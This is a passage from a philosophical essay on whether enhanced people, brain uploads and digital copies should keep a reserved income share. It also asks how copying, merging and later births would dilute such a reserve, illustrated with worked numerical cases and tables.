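These are reasons to exclude people who are dangerous to the others or don't need the money, but enhancement is a poor guide to either. *Weak transhumanism* gives the example of someone whose only enhancement is being able to run at 100 miles an hour. This change is radical, but it gives no serious reason to think her moral status has changed. She is also no easier to copy than before, and she still needs food.

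A definition based on species might remove some enhanced people from the class. Brey (2008) suggests that enhancement could modify people until they were no longer fully identifiable as *Homo sapiens*. Utah's legal definition of a human being might then exclude them. But there is no sharp biological point at which this would happen. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) points out that a woman with a pig's valve in her heart is technically a chimera, a mixture of species, though almost everyone would give her the same status as any other human.

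Loyalty to humanity could be a reason for someone to refuse an enhancement, but it is a weaker reason for excluding people who have already accepted one from the class. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (2016) considers one form of this loyalty, the idea that we should resist radical departures from human nature because it is ours, even if it has no intrinsic value.

### Inherited changes and medical treatment

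A child born with an edited genome did not choose the edit, so expulsion would punish the child for a decision the parents and doctors made. It could also exclude people in later generations at random. If a person carries an edit on one of their two copies of a gene, each of their children has about a 50% chance of inheriting it, so one sister might receive a share while the other did not.

Many edits would be impossible to find by examining the child. Repairing a disease mutation often means restoring the version of the gene that most members already carry, so a DNA test would show nothing unusual and officials would need the clinic's records. If editing disqualified a person, two children with the same genes and abilities could differ in membership because one was edited as an embryo. Excluding that child would do nothing to prevent copying, since editing an embryo's genes does not by itself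 make the later brain easier to copy.

Expelling someone for having an implant would penalize medical treatment. The ALS patient would have to choose between a voice and an income. Without the income, they might then lose the voice too, if they could no longer pay to maintain the device. Tu lists, among the problems reported in implant studies, the loss of functions that participants may depend on.

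An exemption for treatment would help, but the same device can both treat and enhance. Alexander, in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, reports that a stroke patient used an implant from Cortec both to help recover movement and to control a computer. Paradromics describes its platform as designed to "restore and enhance human capabilities". Officials could approve a device as treatment and find years later that its owner was using it to outperform healthy colleagues.

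The 50% threshold would be especially harsh for someone with a slow degenerative disease. Suppose doctors could replace each part of the brain as it failed. A patient who accepted every operation would lose their share once more than half of their brain had been replaced, while one who refused treatment would keep it until the disease killed them.

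## Does a person who uploads keep the share?

A patient with a failing brain might upload all at once instead of going through the long series of operations. If the upload is the same person, a member has moved from a body to a computer, and stopping the payments amounts to expelling them. If the upload is someone else, the member has died, and the upload is at most an heir.

### Is the upload the same person?

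Even a perfect resemblance between a person and their upload would not settle whether the upload keeps the share. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kinds of thoughts and feelings, but Chalmers would still die if someone killed him. To survive, a person needs some continuous link to their earlier self, and philosophers disagree about what that link is.

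On the psychological view, which goes back to John Locke, a person survives as long as their memories, beliefs and intentions carry on, with earlier mental states causing later ones. A conscious upload made from a good enough scan meets this condition, so it is the member and has the member's claim. Bostrom and Shulman take this view, proposing that emulation can "constitute survival". They also think a digital person can survive a transfer from one computer to another, so a later change of hardware would not end the claim.

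The philosopher Eric Olson is the best-known defender of a rival view, that each of us is an animal. Wherever a person sits, there is also a human animal with a working brain, so the animal presumably thinks. If the person were something other than that animal, two beings would be thinking the same thoughts. It is simpler to say the person is the animal. A scan copies information from the animal but doesn't move the animal, so on this view a member who undergoes a destructive upload is dead, and the share ends as it would after any other death. Olson accepts that practical matters such as responsibility may not always follow identity, so a society could still give the upload a share for some other reason.

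Derek Parfit argued that people should care about their psychological connection to a successor, which he called relation R, rather than about identity. Suppose surgeons put the two halves of someone's brain into two new bodies, and both patients wake up with the original's memories. They are two people, so they cannot both be identical to the original, but the original has relation R to both, and each has everything that normally makes survival worth wanting. On this view, an upload can have a good claim to the share without being the member. But so can any other successor with the same connection, and the argument does not determine how to divide the money.

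Chalmers finds strong arguments both for and against the view that a person survives uploading. He thinks it very plausible that someone would survive having their brain replaced gradually, and it is hard to see why doing it in an hour, a minute or all at once would kill them. That suggests people survive instant, destructive uploading. But when the original lives on, the upload naturally seems to be somebody else, and it is hard to see how destroying the original could change that. Chalmers leans towards survival but would hesitate before trying it.

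Of about a thousand philosophers who answered a survey question in 2020, 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation is death, while 28% favoured survival. Their theories of identity probably explain much of the split. Chalmers reports answers from 2009 about a teletransporter, which destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. Among philosophers who favoured a psychological view of identity, 67% thought the traveller would survive, compared with 12% of those who favoured a biological view.

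In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024) showed 128 members of the public a website about two fictional uploads, with clips from a television drama and a video game. Only a minority thought life as an upload would directly continue their previous self. Most saw it as a new chapter, which is about as consistent with keeping the share as with losing it, because a new chapter can belong to the same life. Most were also troubled at the thought of no longer being strictly human. Even so, 38% said they would upload if their body were dying, and 28% said they would accept surviving as a copy. The sample was small, and there was no control group to show whether the clips influenced the answers.

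Debts are a closer comparison to a share, because they also have to belong to someone. UC Santa Barbara's *When brain leaves body, does identity move?* describes a study of a hypothetical case in which people with debts die and surgeons transplant their brains into new bodies. The researchers asked laypeople, accountants, lawyers and bankers whether the debts moved with the brain, and the answer depended on who was asked. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* finds that people's judgements fit a very minimal account of what it takes to survive. If that extends to uploads, it would favour letting them keep the share.

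Public opinion would probably shift once uploads existed. Chalmers expects people to find it hard to believe that friends and relatives who have partly uploaded, and who still behave normally, are unconscious or dead. A law that ended a person's share when they uploaded might then lose public support just as it first began to apply.

### Two claimants after one scan

A non-destructive scan leaves two claimants, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. He says it is natural to hold that BioDave, unlike DigiDave, has rights to Dave's possessions and friends.

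The animal view implies that BioDave, who survives the scan, is Dave, because he is the same animal as before. The closest-continuer theory, on which a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, agrees. But it also implies that DigiDave, the upload, would be Dave if the scan had destroyed BioDave. Chalmers notes that some people find it unacceptable for a person's survival to depend on what happens to somebody else.

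Property rights, though, often depend on who else is alive. A nephew may inherit a house only if the owner has no living children. The closest-continuer theory is therefore easier to defend as a rule for shares than as an account of survival. Under that rule, the biological person receives the share for life, and the upload receives it after that person dies.

Dearnaley, in *3. Uploading*, would split the claim instead. The essay is about votes, rights and moral weight, but the proposal carries over to resources. Each biological individual starts with one claim. A destructive upload inherits that claim, while a non-destructive upload shares it with the original, under rules that they or the society would have to work out. This division rule keeps the number of claims fixed whichever theory of identity is right.

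### How far brain emulation has come

Nobody has uploaded a human or even a fly yet. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. The map covers over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many.

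Programmers soon posted videos of the virtual fly playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined how the demonstrations worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The creator of one demonstration had trained it so heavily on a single music track that it hardly used its visual input and could not play other tracks.

Realistic behaviour can be misleading even in careful work. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring map of a worm to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The simulated body walked much like a real fly, although worms have no legs and the researchers learned nothing about either animal from the model.

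A membership rule would need to avoid counting an imitation of a person as that person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. Dearnaley would count a sufficiently accurate model of a person's behaviour as an upload, however engineers built it. If the reserve did the same, a family might train a chatbot on a dead grandfather's letters and keep collecting his share.

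The first uploads will probably destroy the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that researchers map a brain's wiring after death, by preserving the brain, cutting it into very thin slices and imaging each one. The person would already be legally dead, so the law would need a rule on whether a share that ended at death could resume, perhaps decades later.

It would also be hard to certify that the scan had captured the person's memories. In a survey reported in Gizmodo's *This survey asked neuroscientists if memories can be extracted from the dead*, 312 neuroscientists largely agreed that memories have a physical basis, but not on what it is. Recording a living brain would help, but no method can yet record the individual signals of more than 90% of the neurons at once in any animal species.

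The nearest thing to a model of a whole human brain is a simulation run in China in 2024. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes how researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs, the chips that also run most AI. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells.

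Brain mapping is getting cheaper. Schons thinks new methods could map a mouse brain of 70 million neurons in about five years for $100 million. At the same price per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) estimates that complete emulations of a fruit fly and a zebrafish are three to eight years away, and that a complete human emulation is probably a few decades away.

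Some projects aim at humans sooner. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and notes doubts about its feasibility. Such a model might predict what a brain does without working the way a brain does, which would make it a simulation and not an upload.

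### Four rules applied to one member

Ruth is 80 and has a year to live. She belongs to a class of 1,000 people whose reserve earns $120 million a year, so each member receives $120,000. She needs $60,000 a year to live on. Her upload would need $500 a year if a human uses as much energy as 120 digital minds, the ratio Shulman and Bostrom imagine.

The first case is a destructive scan. If the share ends, as it would at death, the upload receives nothing and the other 999 members gain about $120 each. If the upload keeps the whole share, it receives $120,000, 240 times what it needs. A third rule would scale the payment to a digital mind's lower costs. Ruth's share was twice her cost of living, so the upload would get twice its own, or $1,000, and the other $119,000 would return to the class.

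Under the fourth rule, a trustee holds Ruth's share and pays the full $120,000 to her upload as long as only one instance of her is running. The upload cannot sell the share or use it to support a second instance.

Suppose the scan is non-destructive and Ruth lives out her last year. Ending her share at the scan would leave her without money for food, so the first rule can't take effect until she dies. Giving the upload the whole share would do the same, so the second rule has to divide it. An equal division gives each of them $60,000, which just covers Ruth's needs and is 120 times what the upload needs. Under the third rule, the upload's $1,000 should come out of Ruth's share, or the scan would create a new claim on the other members.

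If the trustee stopped all payments while Ruth and her upload were both active, each would have a reason to want the other gone. It would be safer to keep paying Ruth and leave the scan in storage until she dies.

| Rule | Destructive scan: upload's yearly payment | Non-destructive scan: payments while Ruth lives | Upload's payment after Ruth dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share ends as at death | $0 | Ruth $120,000; upload $0 | $0 |
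| Share passes whole | $120,000 | $60,000 each | $120,000 |
| Smaller entitlement | $1,000 | Ruth $119,000; upload $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Trust for a single instance | $120,000 | Ruth $120,000; upload in storage | $120,000 |

### Ending the share

If uploading ended her share, Ruth would lose only one year's payment, because that is all she would have drawn before dying, though the rule still seems to punish her for escaping death. A healthy 30-year-old with 50 years ahead would give up $6 million. The rule would therefore discourage uploading mostly among people who don't need it to survive. Dearnaley similarly expects that people would not upload if they knew it would make them second-class citizens, except perhaps when it was the only way to avoid death.

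But if Ruth has survived, she now has no income, and someone could switch her off because she lacks $500. The "posthuman" option that Bostrom and Shulman would offer everybody is worth much less to someone who must give up their livelihood to take it.

A separate fund for uploads would answer most of this objection. Import AI (2025) describes a scenario in which humanity deliberately divides itself. Some people stay unaugmented on Earth, while others upload or merge with machines and leave the planet, and machine systems watch over both groups. In that scenario, a person who gave up a share of the human reserve by uploading could receive a share of another reserve.

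### Letting the upload keep it

The main objection to letting uploads keep whole shares is that the reserve might stop supporting biological life. Suppose that each year 12 members of Ruth's class reach the end of their lives and 12 babies join with their own shares. If all 12 older members upload and keep their shares, the class grows by 12 a year. After about 83 years, it has 1,000 uploads and 1,000 biological members, and each share has fallen to $60,000, exactly what a human needs to live. After that, the biological members can't live on their payments, while the uploads still get more than 100 times what they need. If the class admitted no newcomers, the whole reserve would eventually belong to uploads.

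The trust does not prevent this because, although it stops one member from becoming many, it pays each upload as much as the second rule does, for as long as the upload runs. If payments matched costs instead, the same decline to $60,000 would take about 10,000 years.

Biological members could also live very long lives. Bostrom and Shulman expect that advanced AI could give humans perfect health and extreme longevity, and a biological member who lived for a thousand years would keep a share for as long as an upload with the same lifespan. That is a reason to apply any time limit to every share, not only to those held by uploads.

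Speed is a stronger reason to treat uploads differently. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. If running costs rise in proportion to speed, $120,000 would let Ruth's upload experience 240 years in each calendar year. It could also work 240 times as fast as its biological neighbours. Dearnaley fears a society in which only "breeders" stay biological, and even they upload as soon as they can. To prevent this, Dearnaley would deny uploads some of their digital advantages or attach drawbacks to them, such as closer supervision. A smaller share could be another drawback.

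### Matching the share to an upload's costs

The third rule assumes that uploads are cheap to run, but the first ones would not be. Schons estimates that even a very simple simulation of a human brain would need about 20,000 GPUs and would still run slowly. If each GPU cost $2 an hour, running the simulation for a year would cost about $350 million, nearly three times the income of Ruth's whole class. The rule would need a ceiling, and one human share is the obvious choice. Early uploads would then have to find most of the money elsewhere.

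An upload could also object that biological members who live cheaply don't get smaller payments. A frugal monk in Ruth's class would receive the same $120,000 as everyone else. The best answer is that the difference between a monk's needs and a banker's is small and partly chosen, whereas a human cannot choose to live on $500. If differing interests can justify unequal treatment of beings of equal status, a 120-fold difference in needs seems a fair example.

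Uncertainty about whether Ruth survived uploading also favours a small payment. If the society ends her share and she survived, she loses everything she lives on. If it pays the whole share and she died, the other members give $120,000 a year to a stranger. Paying $1,000 a year keeps her running if she is alive, and costs each of the others about a dollar a year if she isn't. The society could still hold the $1,000 in trust, so that starting a second instance would not bring in a second payment.

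This reasoning works for a reserve that covers the cost of living, but not for a reserve of stars. Nobody needs two million stars to stay alive, so an upload's lower needs are no reason to reduce its portion. The trust suits a reserve of stars better, because biological members would still have far more than they could use even if most of the others uploaded and kept their shares.

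## What happens to the share when a person makes copies?

Equal shares are simple to hand out when everyone agrees how many people there are. In *How Robots and Monsters Might Break* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel observes that principles of equal rights assume that individuals can be counted and stay distinct over time. Uploading makes that assumption doubtful, since Ruth and her upload both claimed the same share. Copying can make it false, because anyone who can make one copy can probably make thousands, and each will remember having been a member all its life.

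### Five rules and nine copies

Omar, who is 40, belongs to a class of 100 people whose reserve earns $12 million a year, so each member receives $120,000. As in Ruth's class, a human needs $60,000 a year to live and a digital mind needs $500. Omar has a non-destructive scan and starts nine digital copies of himself. There are then ten minds with his memories, one of them still in his body.

If every copy gets a full share, 109 claimants divide the reserve and each receives about $110,092. Omar and his nine copies collect about $1.1 million together, and each of the other 99 members loses $9,908. The others could still live on their payments, but nothing stops Omar from making more copies. With 100 copies, he would reduce every payment to $60,000, and any further copy would leave the biological members with less than they need. If all 100 members made nine copies each, 1,000 claimants would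 receive $12,000 each. Each member and their copies would together receive $120,000, the same as the member's original share, but the humans could no longer live on their own payments.

Under the division rule, the ten have one share between them and the other 99 lose nothing. An equal split gives each of the ten $12,000, which is 24 times what a copy needs but only a fifth of what Omar needs. It would make more sense to cover everyone's living costs first and then split the remaining $55,500 equally. Omar would get $65,550 and each copy $6,050. If living costs were covered first, one share could keep Omar and up to 120 copies alive.

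The society could also pay the whole share to one designated instance, presumably Omar, and leave the copies to live on gifts or wages. Or the ten could hold the share jointly, through something like a family trust, with no fixed portions. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related AI instances may have "shared collective rights and responsibilities", and give intellectual property and reputation as examples. Income is harder to share than a reputation, because the others cannot spend what one instance has already spent. If the trust worked by majority vote, the nine copies could outvote Omar and leave him with nothing, so its terms would have to guarantee him a living.

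Under the forfeiture rule, all ten get nothing and each of the other members gains $1,212.

| Rule | Omar | Each of nine copies | The ten together | Each of the other 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full share for every copy | $110,092 | $110,092 | $1,100,917 | $110,092 |
| One share, divided equally | $12,000 | $12,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| One designated instance (Omar) | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
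| Joint holding | As the ten decide | As the ten decide | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Forfeiture | $0 | $0 | $0 | $121,212 |

### Where the division rule comes from

The division rule adapts Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion about votes, which is meant to keep elections from going to whoever can afford the most clones. A vote matters in comparison with other people's votes, so ten instances with a tenth of a vote each have as much influence together as Omar had alone. The reasoning applies only partly to money, because each instance also needs money to stay alive.

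Dearnaley's rule for splitting a claim with an upload, in *3. Uploading*, also covers later copies, because it counts "the original biological individual, back when they were individual". In effect, the society issues each person's claim once, at birth, and any copies must divide it or assign it to one of them. Dearnaley and Herd, in *After Alignment*, describe this as part of an ethical system that humans would want, not as a discovery about moral truth. The rule is easy to administer because officials can count the shares using only the registers of births and deaths.

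Dividing a person's claims among copies is less convincing for rights that cannot be divided. A copy could have a tenth of a vote, but not a tenth of a right not to be tortured. In *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) argues that systems of individual rights need stable, countable persons. *New in Draft*, an excerpt from that paper, describes an AI person named Shriya who duplicates herself. Schwitzgebel thinks the duplicate should probably get half of Shriya's money, but probably deserves just as much right as Shriya to rescue, healthcare, legal protection and free speech. A reserved share is money, so a society could divide it among copies and leave each copy's other rights whole.

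Identical twins are an awkward precedent for the rule, because they begin as one embryo, yet everyone would give each twin a full share. Similarity cannot justify treating copies differently from twins, since two copies that have lived apart for decades may be less alike than twins are. But a person could make a million copies the day before a census, as the rich man in Schwitzgebel's example does, and nobody can do that with twins. This is a good reason to limit the number of claims, but it does not affect what a particular copy deserves.

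### The copy did not choose to be made

One of the nine copies wakes up on a server. It remembers Omar's childhood, his marriage and an income of $120,000. It now has either $12,000 or nothing, because of a procedure that ended before the copy existed.

Omar might tell the copy to be grateful, since otherwise it would not exist. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, reject this kind of answer. In their example, someone builds a robot with a human-grade mind for $1,000, then decides that the $10 a month for its upkeep would be better spent on a magazine subscription. They compare the builder to parents who painlessly kill their nine-year-old because they want to buy a boat. The child owes his existence to his parents, but that does not entitle them to kill him.

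This shows that Omar cannot abandon his copies, but not that the other 99 members owe them full shares. If a farmer has ten children, each may inherit a tenth of the farm, but the neighbours do not owe the family nine more farms. A copy therefore has a much stronger complaint against a rule that leaves it with nothing than against one that leaves it with a tenth of a share.

A defender of the division rule could also say that the copy did choose. It remembers reading the terms and signing the form, exactly as Omar does. If memories and intentions make Omar the same person from one day to the next, they connect the copy to that signature just as well. Bostrom and Shulman draw a similar parallel, noting that we already hold people responsible for what they did earlier in their lives. The reply fails if being the same person means being the same animal, because the copy is then someone new who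 was never asked to agree.

Even on the psychological view, Omar's consent is suspect if the rule always pays the biological original. He may have signed because he expected to wake up as the one with the money. A lottery among the ten would make him take the copies' position more seriously. The lottery would have to exclude the money he needs to live on, though, because otherwise he might lose and starve.

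A more serious problem is that the people who make the most copies will tend to be those who accept the worst terms for them. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent may not protect even AIs as capable as human adults, since an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass" if employers wanted such workers. Someone willing to have nothing could make a million copies that would all consent to the same terms. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, have a related worry about AI designed to want to sacrifice itself cheerfully for its creators. Consent can justify giving a copy less than a full share, but not less than it needs to keep running.

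The designated-instance rule is weak here even if Omar is generous, because his copies would depend on him for everything. *New in Draft* describes a hypothetical case in which Shriya, who loves science and hates housework, makes a duplicate to stay at home. The duplicate is miserable and cannot leave. Even a small income of its own would allow a copy to leave.

A compulsory endowment would provide that income. Before starting a copy, the maker would have to set aside enough to support it, much like the bond that Shulman and Bostrom imagine for parents. Schwitzgebel and Garza supply the moral basis, arguing that anyone who deliberately creates a human-grade mind has a duty to support it, or at least to give it a fair start. If a fund earned 2% a year after inflation, $25,000 would pay a copy $500 a year indefinitely. Nine copies would cost Omar $225,000, or nearly four years of what he has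 left after his own living costs.

The law would also have to set a minimum speed for copies. *New in Draft* points out that someone who wanted many copies could save money by running them at a tenth or a hundredth of normal speed. If costs fell in proportion, a copy running at a hundredth of normal speed would need only $5 a year, but would experience less than four days in that time.

The remaining option is to penalize only the maker. This spares the copies, but it does not protect the other members if the copies still get shares. Suppose the society takes away Omar's share and gives one to each of his nine copies. Each of the 108 claimants now receives $111,111, so the copies collect $1 million between them. A man who cared more about the success of minds like his own than about his own comfort might gladly give up his share for that. Bostrom and Shulman observe that threats of personal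 punishment may not deter minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a group's goals.

Taking Omar's income could also impoverish copies he was supporting. When an upload copies itself, both instances remember deciding to do it, so a court might need the computer's logs to establish which one to punish.

Copies are best protected if they bring no new claim on the class, their maker pays an endowment before starting them, and any later fine goes towards their upkeep. Copies whose makers have no money or have disappeared would still need support. If the class paid $500 a year for each of nine abandoned copies, it would cost the other 99 members about $45 each a year. But 24,000 abandoned copies would use up the whole reserve, so the class could not promise to support an unlimited number.

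### Copies that differ just enough

A society that gives shares to new persons but not to copies needs a rule for telling them apart. In an online debate about dividing up future computing power, one participant objected that such a rule creates a strange incentive to make minds as close to one's own as possible while keeping them different enough to qualify. If the law required a 5% difference, Omar would make nine minds that were 5.1% different from his, with another taste in music and a few invented holidays, and all nine would get shares.

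There may be no natural line between having a child and making a copy. *New in Draft* describes a continuum of ways to make an AI person. At one end, two adults blend their initial settings to produce an infant and raise it slowly. At the other, an adult duplicates itself. In between, parents might choose a toddler or an adolescent from a library of successful models and add some variation.

A sliding scale would avoid having a threshold at all. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, offers a measure of how much of one mind's pattern another mind carries. In its simplest form, an identity u is a set of independent pieces of information, and all the minds that hold a piece split the credit for it equally. Let H(X) be the amount of information in a piece X, n(X) the number of active minds that hold it, and H(u) the total for the whole identity. The connection of mind i to u is then

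c = (1/H(u)) × Σ H(X)/n(X),

where the sum covers the pieces that i and u have in common. If nobody else holds any of the pieces, ten identical instances score a tenth each, which matches an equal division of the share.

Suppose a near-copy received a new share in proportion to the information that only it held. Hendrycks does not propose this rule, and it would be easy to exploit. A mind that was 5% new would get about 5% of a share, or $6,000 a year, which is 12 times its running costs. Twenty such minds would together draw a full share, and Omar could make 2,000. He could also easily make each one more novel by giving it random false memories, because random data count as a lot of information on this kind of measure. Hendrycks leaves open whether to count all information or only psychological contents, but counting only psychological contents would not prevent this, since false memories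 are psychological.

Deciding shares by where a mind came from works better than deciding them by how different it is. Under the issued-once rule, a mind made from Omar's scan draws on Omar's share however much anyone edits it, and a blend of Omar and his wife draws on both of theirs. Making near-copies therefore brings no additional share. The rule depends on scanner operators keeping honest records. It is also hard on a mind that retains so little of Omar that it is someone new, because it would still have only a portion of his share. That mind would still be better off than an AI designed from scratch, which gets nothing because only human births can add members to the class.

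### Splitting, merging and deletion

Dearnaley thinks that copies could probably also merge again after anything from minutes to months apart. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe how a "fission-fusion monster", a human-grade AI that divides and merges at will, could exploit a welfare system. On 1 November it splits into a million entities, and each applies for unemployment benefits. They all vote on 2 November, and on 3 November they merge into one being that has a million payments and whose candidate has won the election. Omar could likewise collect many shares from a reserve that paid full shares once a year, by starting his copies the night before the payment and merging with them the morning after.

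Waiting periods and quotas only slow this down. *New in Draft* considers letting each AI person split once a year, but a population that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years. Even if duplicates had to wait seven years to vote, the result might be chaos after a few elections. Under the division rule, splitting brings in no money, whatever the timing.

A merger between two members is harder to handle. If Omar and his neighbour Lena both uploaded and then merged, it would be safer to give the merged mind one share and restore the other if they separated again. The merged mind might expect two shares because it came from two births, but allowing this would let every dying member merge into a healthy one to keep a share from ending, and a few merged minds might eventually hold most of the reserve.

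The philosopher David Lewis's account of splitting fits the division rule well. In "Survival and Identity" (1976), he argued that if one person becomes two, there were two persons all along, who shared a single body and mind until the split. They are like two roads that share a stretch before they fork. A pedestrian who crosses that stretch has crossed one road for practical purposes, and Lewis thought we could likewise count the two persons as one until they split.

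On this view, ten persons were present at Omar's birth, and the society issued them one share, which they own together. Each of them also took part in the decision to make copies, so a copy's complaint that it never chose this is much weaker. The view becomes awkward if we count all the persons before the split. The number of people Omar was at birth would then depend on what he did at 40, and a member who planned a million copies could demand a million shares in advance. Rachael Briggs and Daniel Nolan use this feature to argue that a being's future splits could greatly increase its moral weight now.

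An equal division gives the copies a reason to want each other gone. If someone deletes one of the ten, the payment to each of the other nine rises from $12,000 to $13,333. Deleting a copy may be worse after the copies have diverged. Hendrycks compares deleting identical copies to shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, which leaves the play intact. Once the copies have had different conversations and formed different memories, deleting one destroys something that exists nowhere else. Schwitzgebel and Garza similarly think the death of one of five duplicates ten minutes after the split is less of a tragedy than the death of a unique person.

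How much duplicates differ may not be all that matters. *New in Draft* also considers two duplicates who split twenty years ago and have lived almost identical lives since. If one of them died, the person married to that one would still have lost their spouse.

People disagree about whether exact copies matter separately, but the dispute makes little difference to Omar's copies, which will stop being exact copies as soon as they read different emails. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* describes an "Ignore-Copies" view, on which copying a happy experience adds no happiness because there is no definite number of physical copies. Bostrom and Shulman disagree, holding that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one.

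The society could remove the financial motive for deleting a copy by returning its portion to the class instead of giving it to the other nine. Copies that merged willingly would keep their portions. Investigators would then have to tell a willing merger from a killing, which could be difficult if the only witnesses were the beneficiaries.

### Why should copying cost someone the share?

The division rule already ensures that copying brings in no extra money, so forfeiture needs another justification. It could be a way to prevent copying, a punishment for it, or simply the end of a person's eligibility.

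Bostrom and Shulman would limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to prevent people from making them. In a reserve with a division rule, the main thing left to prevent is fraud. If the class admits uploads, Omar might hide a copy by registering it as a separate person under another name. A penalty of one share would deter him from stealing one share only if he were more likely than not to be caught. The penalty should be for the false registration rather than for copying, since a person who declares every copy takes nothing from anyone.

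Forfeiture makes sense as a punishment only if Omar has done something wrong. Making copies and abandoning them is wrong, but if each copy has an endowment and a good life, it is hard to say whom he has wronged. Forfeiture also gives him no reason to stop after the first copy. If he has 40 years ahead of him, he loses $4.8 million whether he makes one copy or a million. A fine for each copy would be a better deterrent.

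Taking the share away for life from anyone who makes copies would also catch some trivial cases. *New in Draft* mentions Robin Hanson's idea that a person who can't decide whether to marry might run a thousand duplicates to think it over, and take their advice if nine hundred agree. The duplicates would then cease to exist, perhaps in despair or perhaps relieved to be finished. There are serious objections to treating minds this way, but taking away the person's income would not help the duplicates.

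Taking the share from Omar would be hard to distinguish from punishing him, because he would permanently lose income for something he did on one afternoon. The society could say that he has left the class of non-copying humans, much as someone who emigrates may lose a benefit meant for residents, but a person who emigrates can usually come back. If Omar could return to the class once he had no copies, the society would be offering him $120,000 a year to delete nine minds, so it would have to make the loss permanent.

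Some people will be copied without their consent. Bostrom and Shulman include involuntary copying among the abuses that could happen unseen inside a computer, and say that pirating a digital mind can be tantamount to kidnapping. A victim has done nothing to deserve punishment, and the threat of losing the share could prevent the crime only by making people more careful with their scans. A victim would lose the share only under the eligibility view, because it depends on whether copies exist, not on who made them.

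Expelling members who were copied without their consent would give criminals a powerful threat. A thief with Omar's scan could threaten to run it unless Omar paid, and Omar might pay almost anything up to $4.8 million. Each of the other members would gain $1,212 a year if the thief ran it. Forfeiture should therefore apply only to members who knowingly copy themselves or let someone else do it, and the money should go into a fund for abandoned copies instead of to the other members.

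The division rule needs a similar exception, because nine pirated copies would otherwise cut Omar's portion to $12,000, just as nine copies he made himself would. He should keep his whole share. The pirated copies don't remember deciding to make copies, so nobody can claim they consented, and they should have first claim on the thief's assets. If the thief has none, the fund could pay each copy $500 a year. Some members would probably stage thefts to get this support for their copies, but they would gain only the copies' running costs.

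## Should the class be closed at a founding date or open to descendants?

The division rule for copies is based on the assumption that every human birth creates one new share, but births create no shares in a closed founding cohort, which admits only people alive on a fixed day.

### Four ways to treat later births

A closed class can let members leave their shares to heirs, which is how Congress set up the Osage roll in 1906 and the Alaska Native corporations in 1971. Alternatively, each share can end when its holder dies, leaving more for the survivors. This is how a tontine works, an old form of investment in which the longest-lived investors collected the payments of those who had died. If 1,000 founders share $120 million a year, the last ten alive each get $12 million a year. The society would have to decide in advance who gets the reserve after the last founder dies.

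An open class might admit anyone with at least one member parent. Two members who have two children together replace themselves, but if each has two children with an outsider, they add four new members. If the class began with all living humans, there would be few outsiders at first. Later there might be many, including uploads who had lost membership but could still become parents through stored eggs or sperm.

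A generational limit would slow this growth, for example by admitting the founders' children and grandchildren but nobody after them. But it would have odd results if people lived for centuries. A child born to a 300-year-old founder would get a share, while the founder's 200-year-old great-great-grandchild would not.

Suppose a class starts with 1,000 founders who all have children with other members. Nobody dies, and each couple has two children, so a new generation of 1,000 arrives every 30 years.

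| Design | Effect of a birth | Effect of a death | Each founder's share after 90 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, inherited | The child waits to inherit | The heirs take the share | 100% of its first value |
| Closed, ends at death | None | The survivors' shares rise | 100% |
| Open to anyone with a member parent | The child gets a share | The other members' shares rise | 25% |
| Open as far as grandchildren | The child gets a share if within the limit | The other members' shares rise | 33% |

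If nobody dies, the two closed designs are the same in practice, because no heir ever inherits.

### How fast births dilute a fixed pool

If a pool stays the same size and the class grows by a fraction g each year, then after t years each share is worth (1 + g)^(−t) of its original value. At 1% annual growth, a share halves roughly every 70 years and falls to about 37% of its original value after a century. At 2%, it halves roughly every 35 years and falls to about 14% after a century.

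At present, deaths offset most of the growth from births. In a stable population where people live for 80 years, about one person in 80 dies each year, which frees as many shares as births create. If deaths stopped and births continued at the same rate, the class would grow by 1.25% a year, and each share would fall to 29% of its original size in a century. This may not be a remote concern, since Astral Codex Ten suggests that people in the *AI 2040* scenario will probably have conquered ageing by 2100.

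Long lives alone don't cause exponential growth, though. If each couple has two children and then stops, every generation is the same size, and the class grows by a fixed number of people each generation. Without deaths, 1% annual growth would require about 2.7 children per couple, if they had them at around 30, or couples who kept having more children every few decades. If couples averaged 1.5 children, each generation would be three-quarters the size of the one before, and the class would never exceed four times its founding size.

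| Years since founding | 1% annual growth | 2% annual growth | Two children per couple | 1.5 children per couple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 14% | 25% | 37% |
| 300 | 5% | 0.3% | 9% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | Less than 0.000001% | 3% | 25% |

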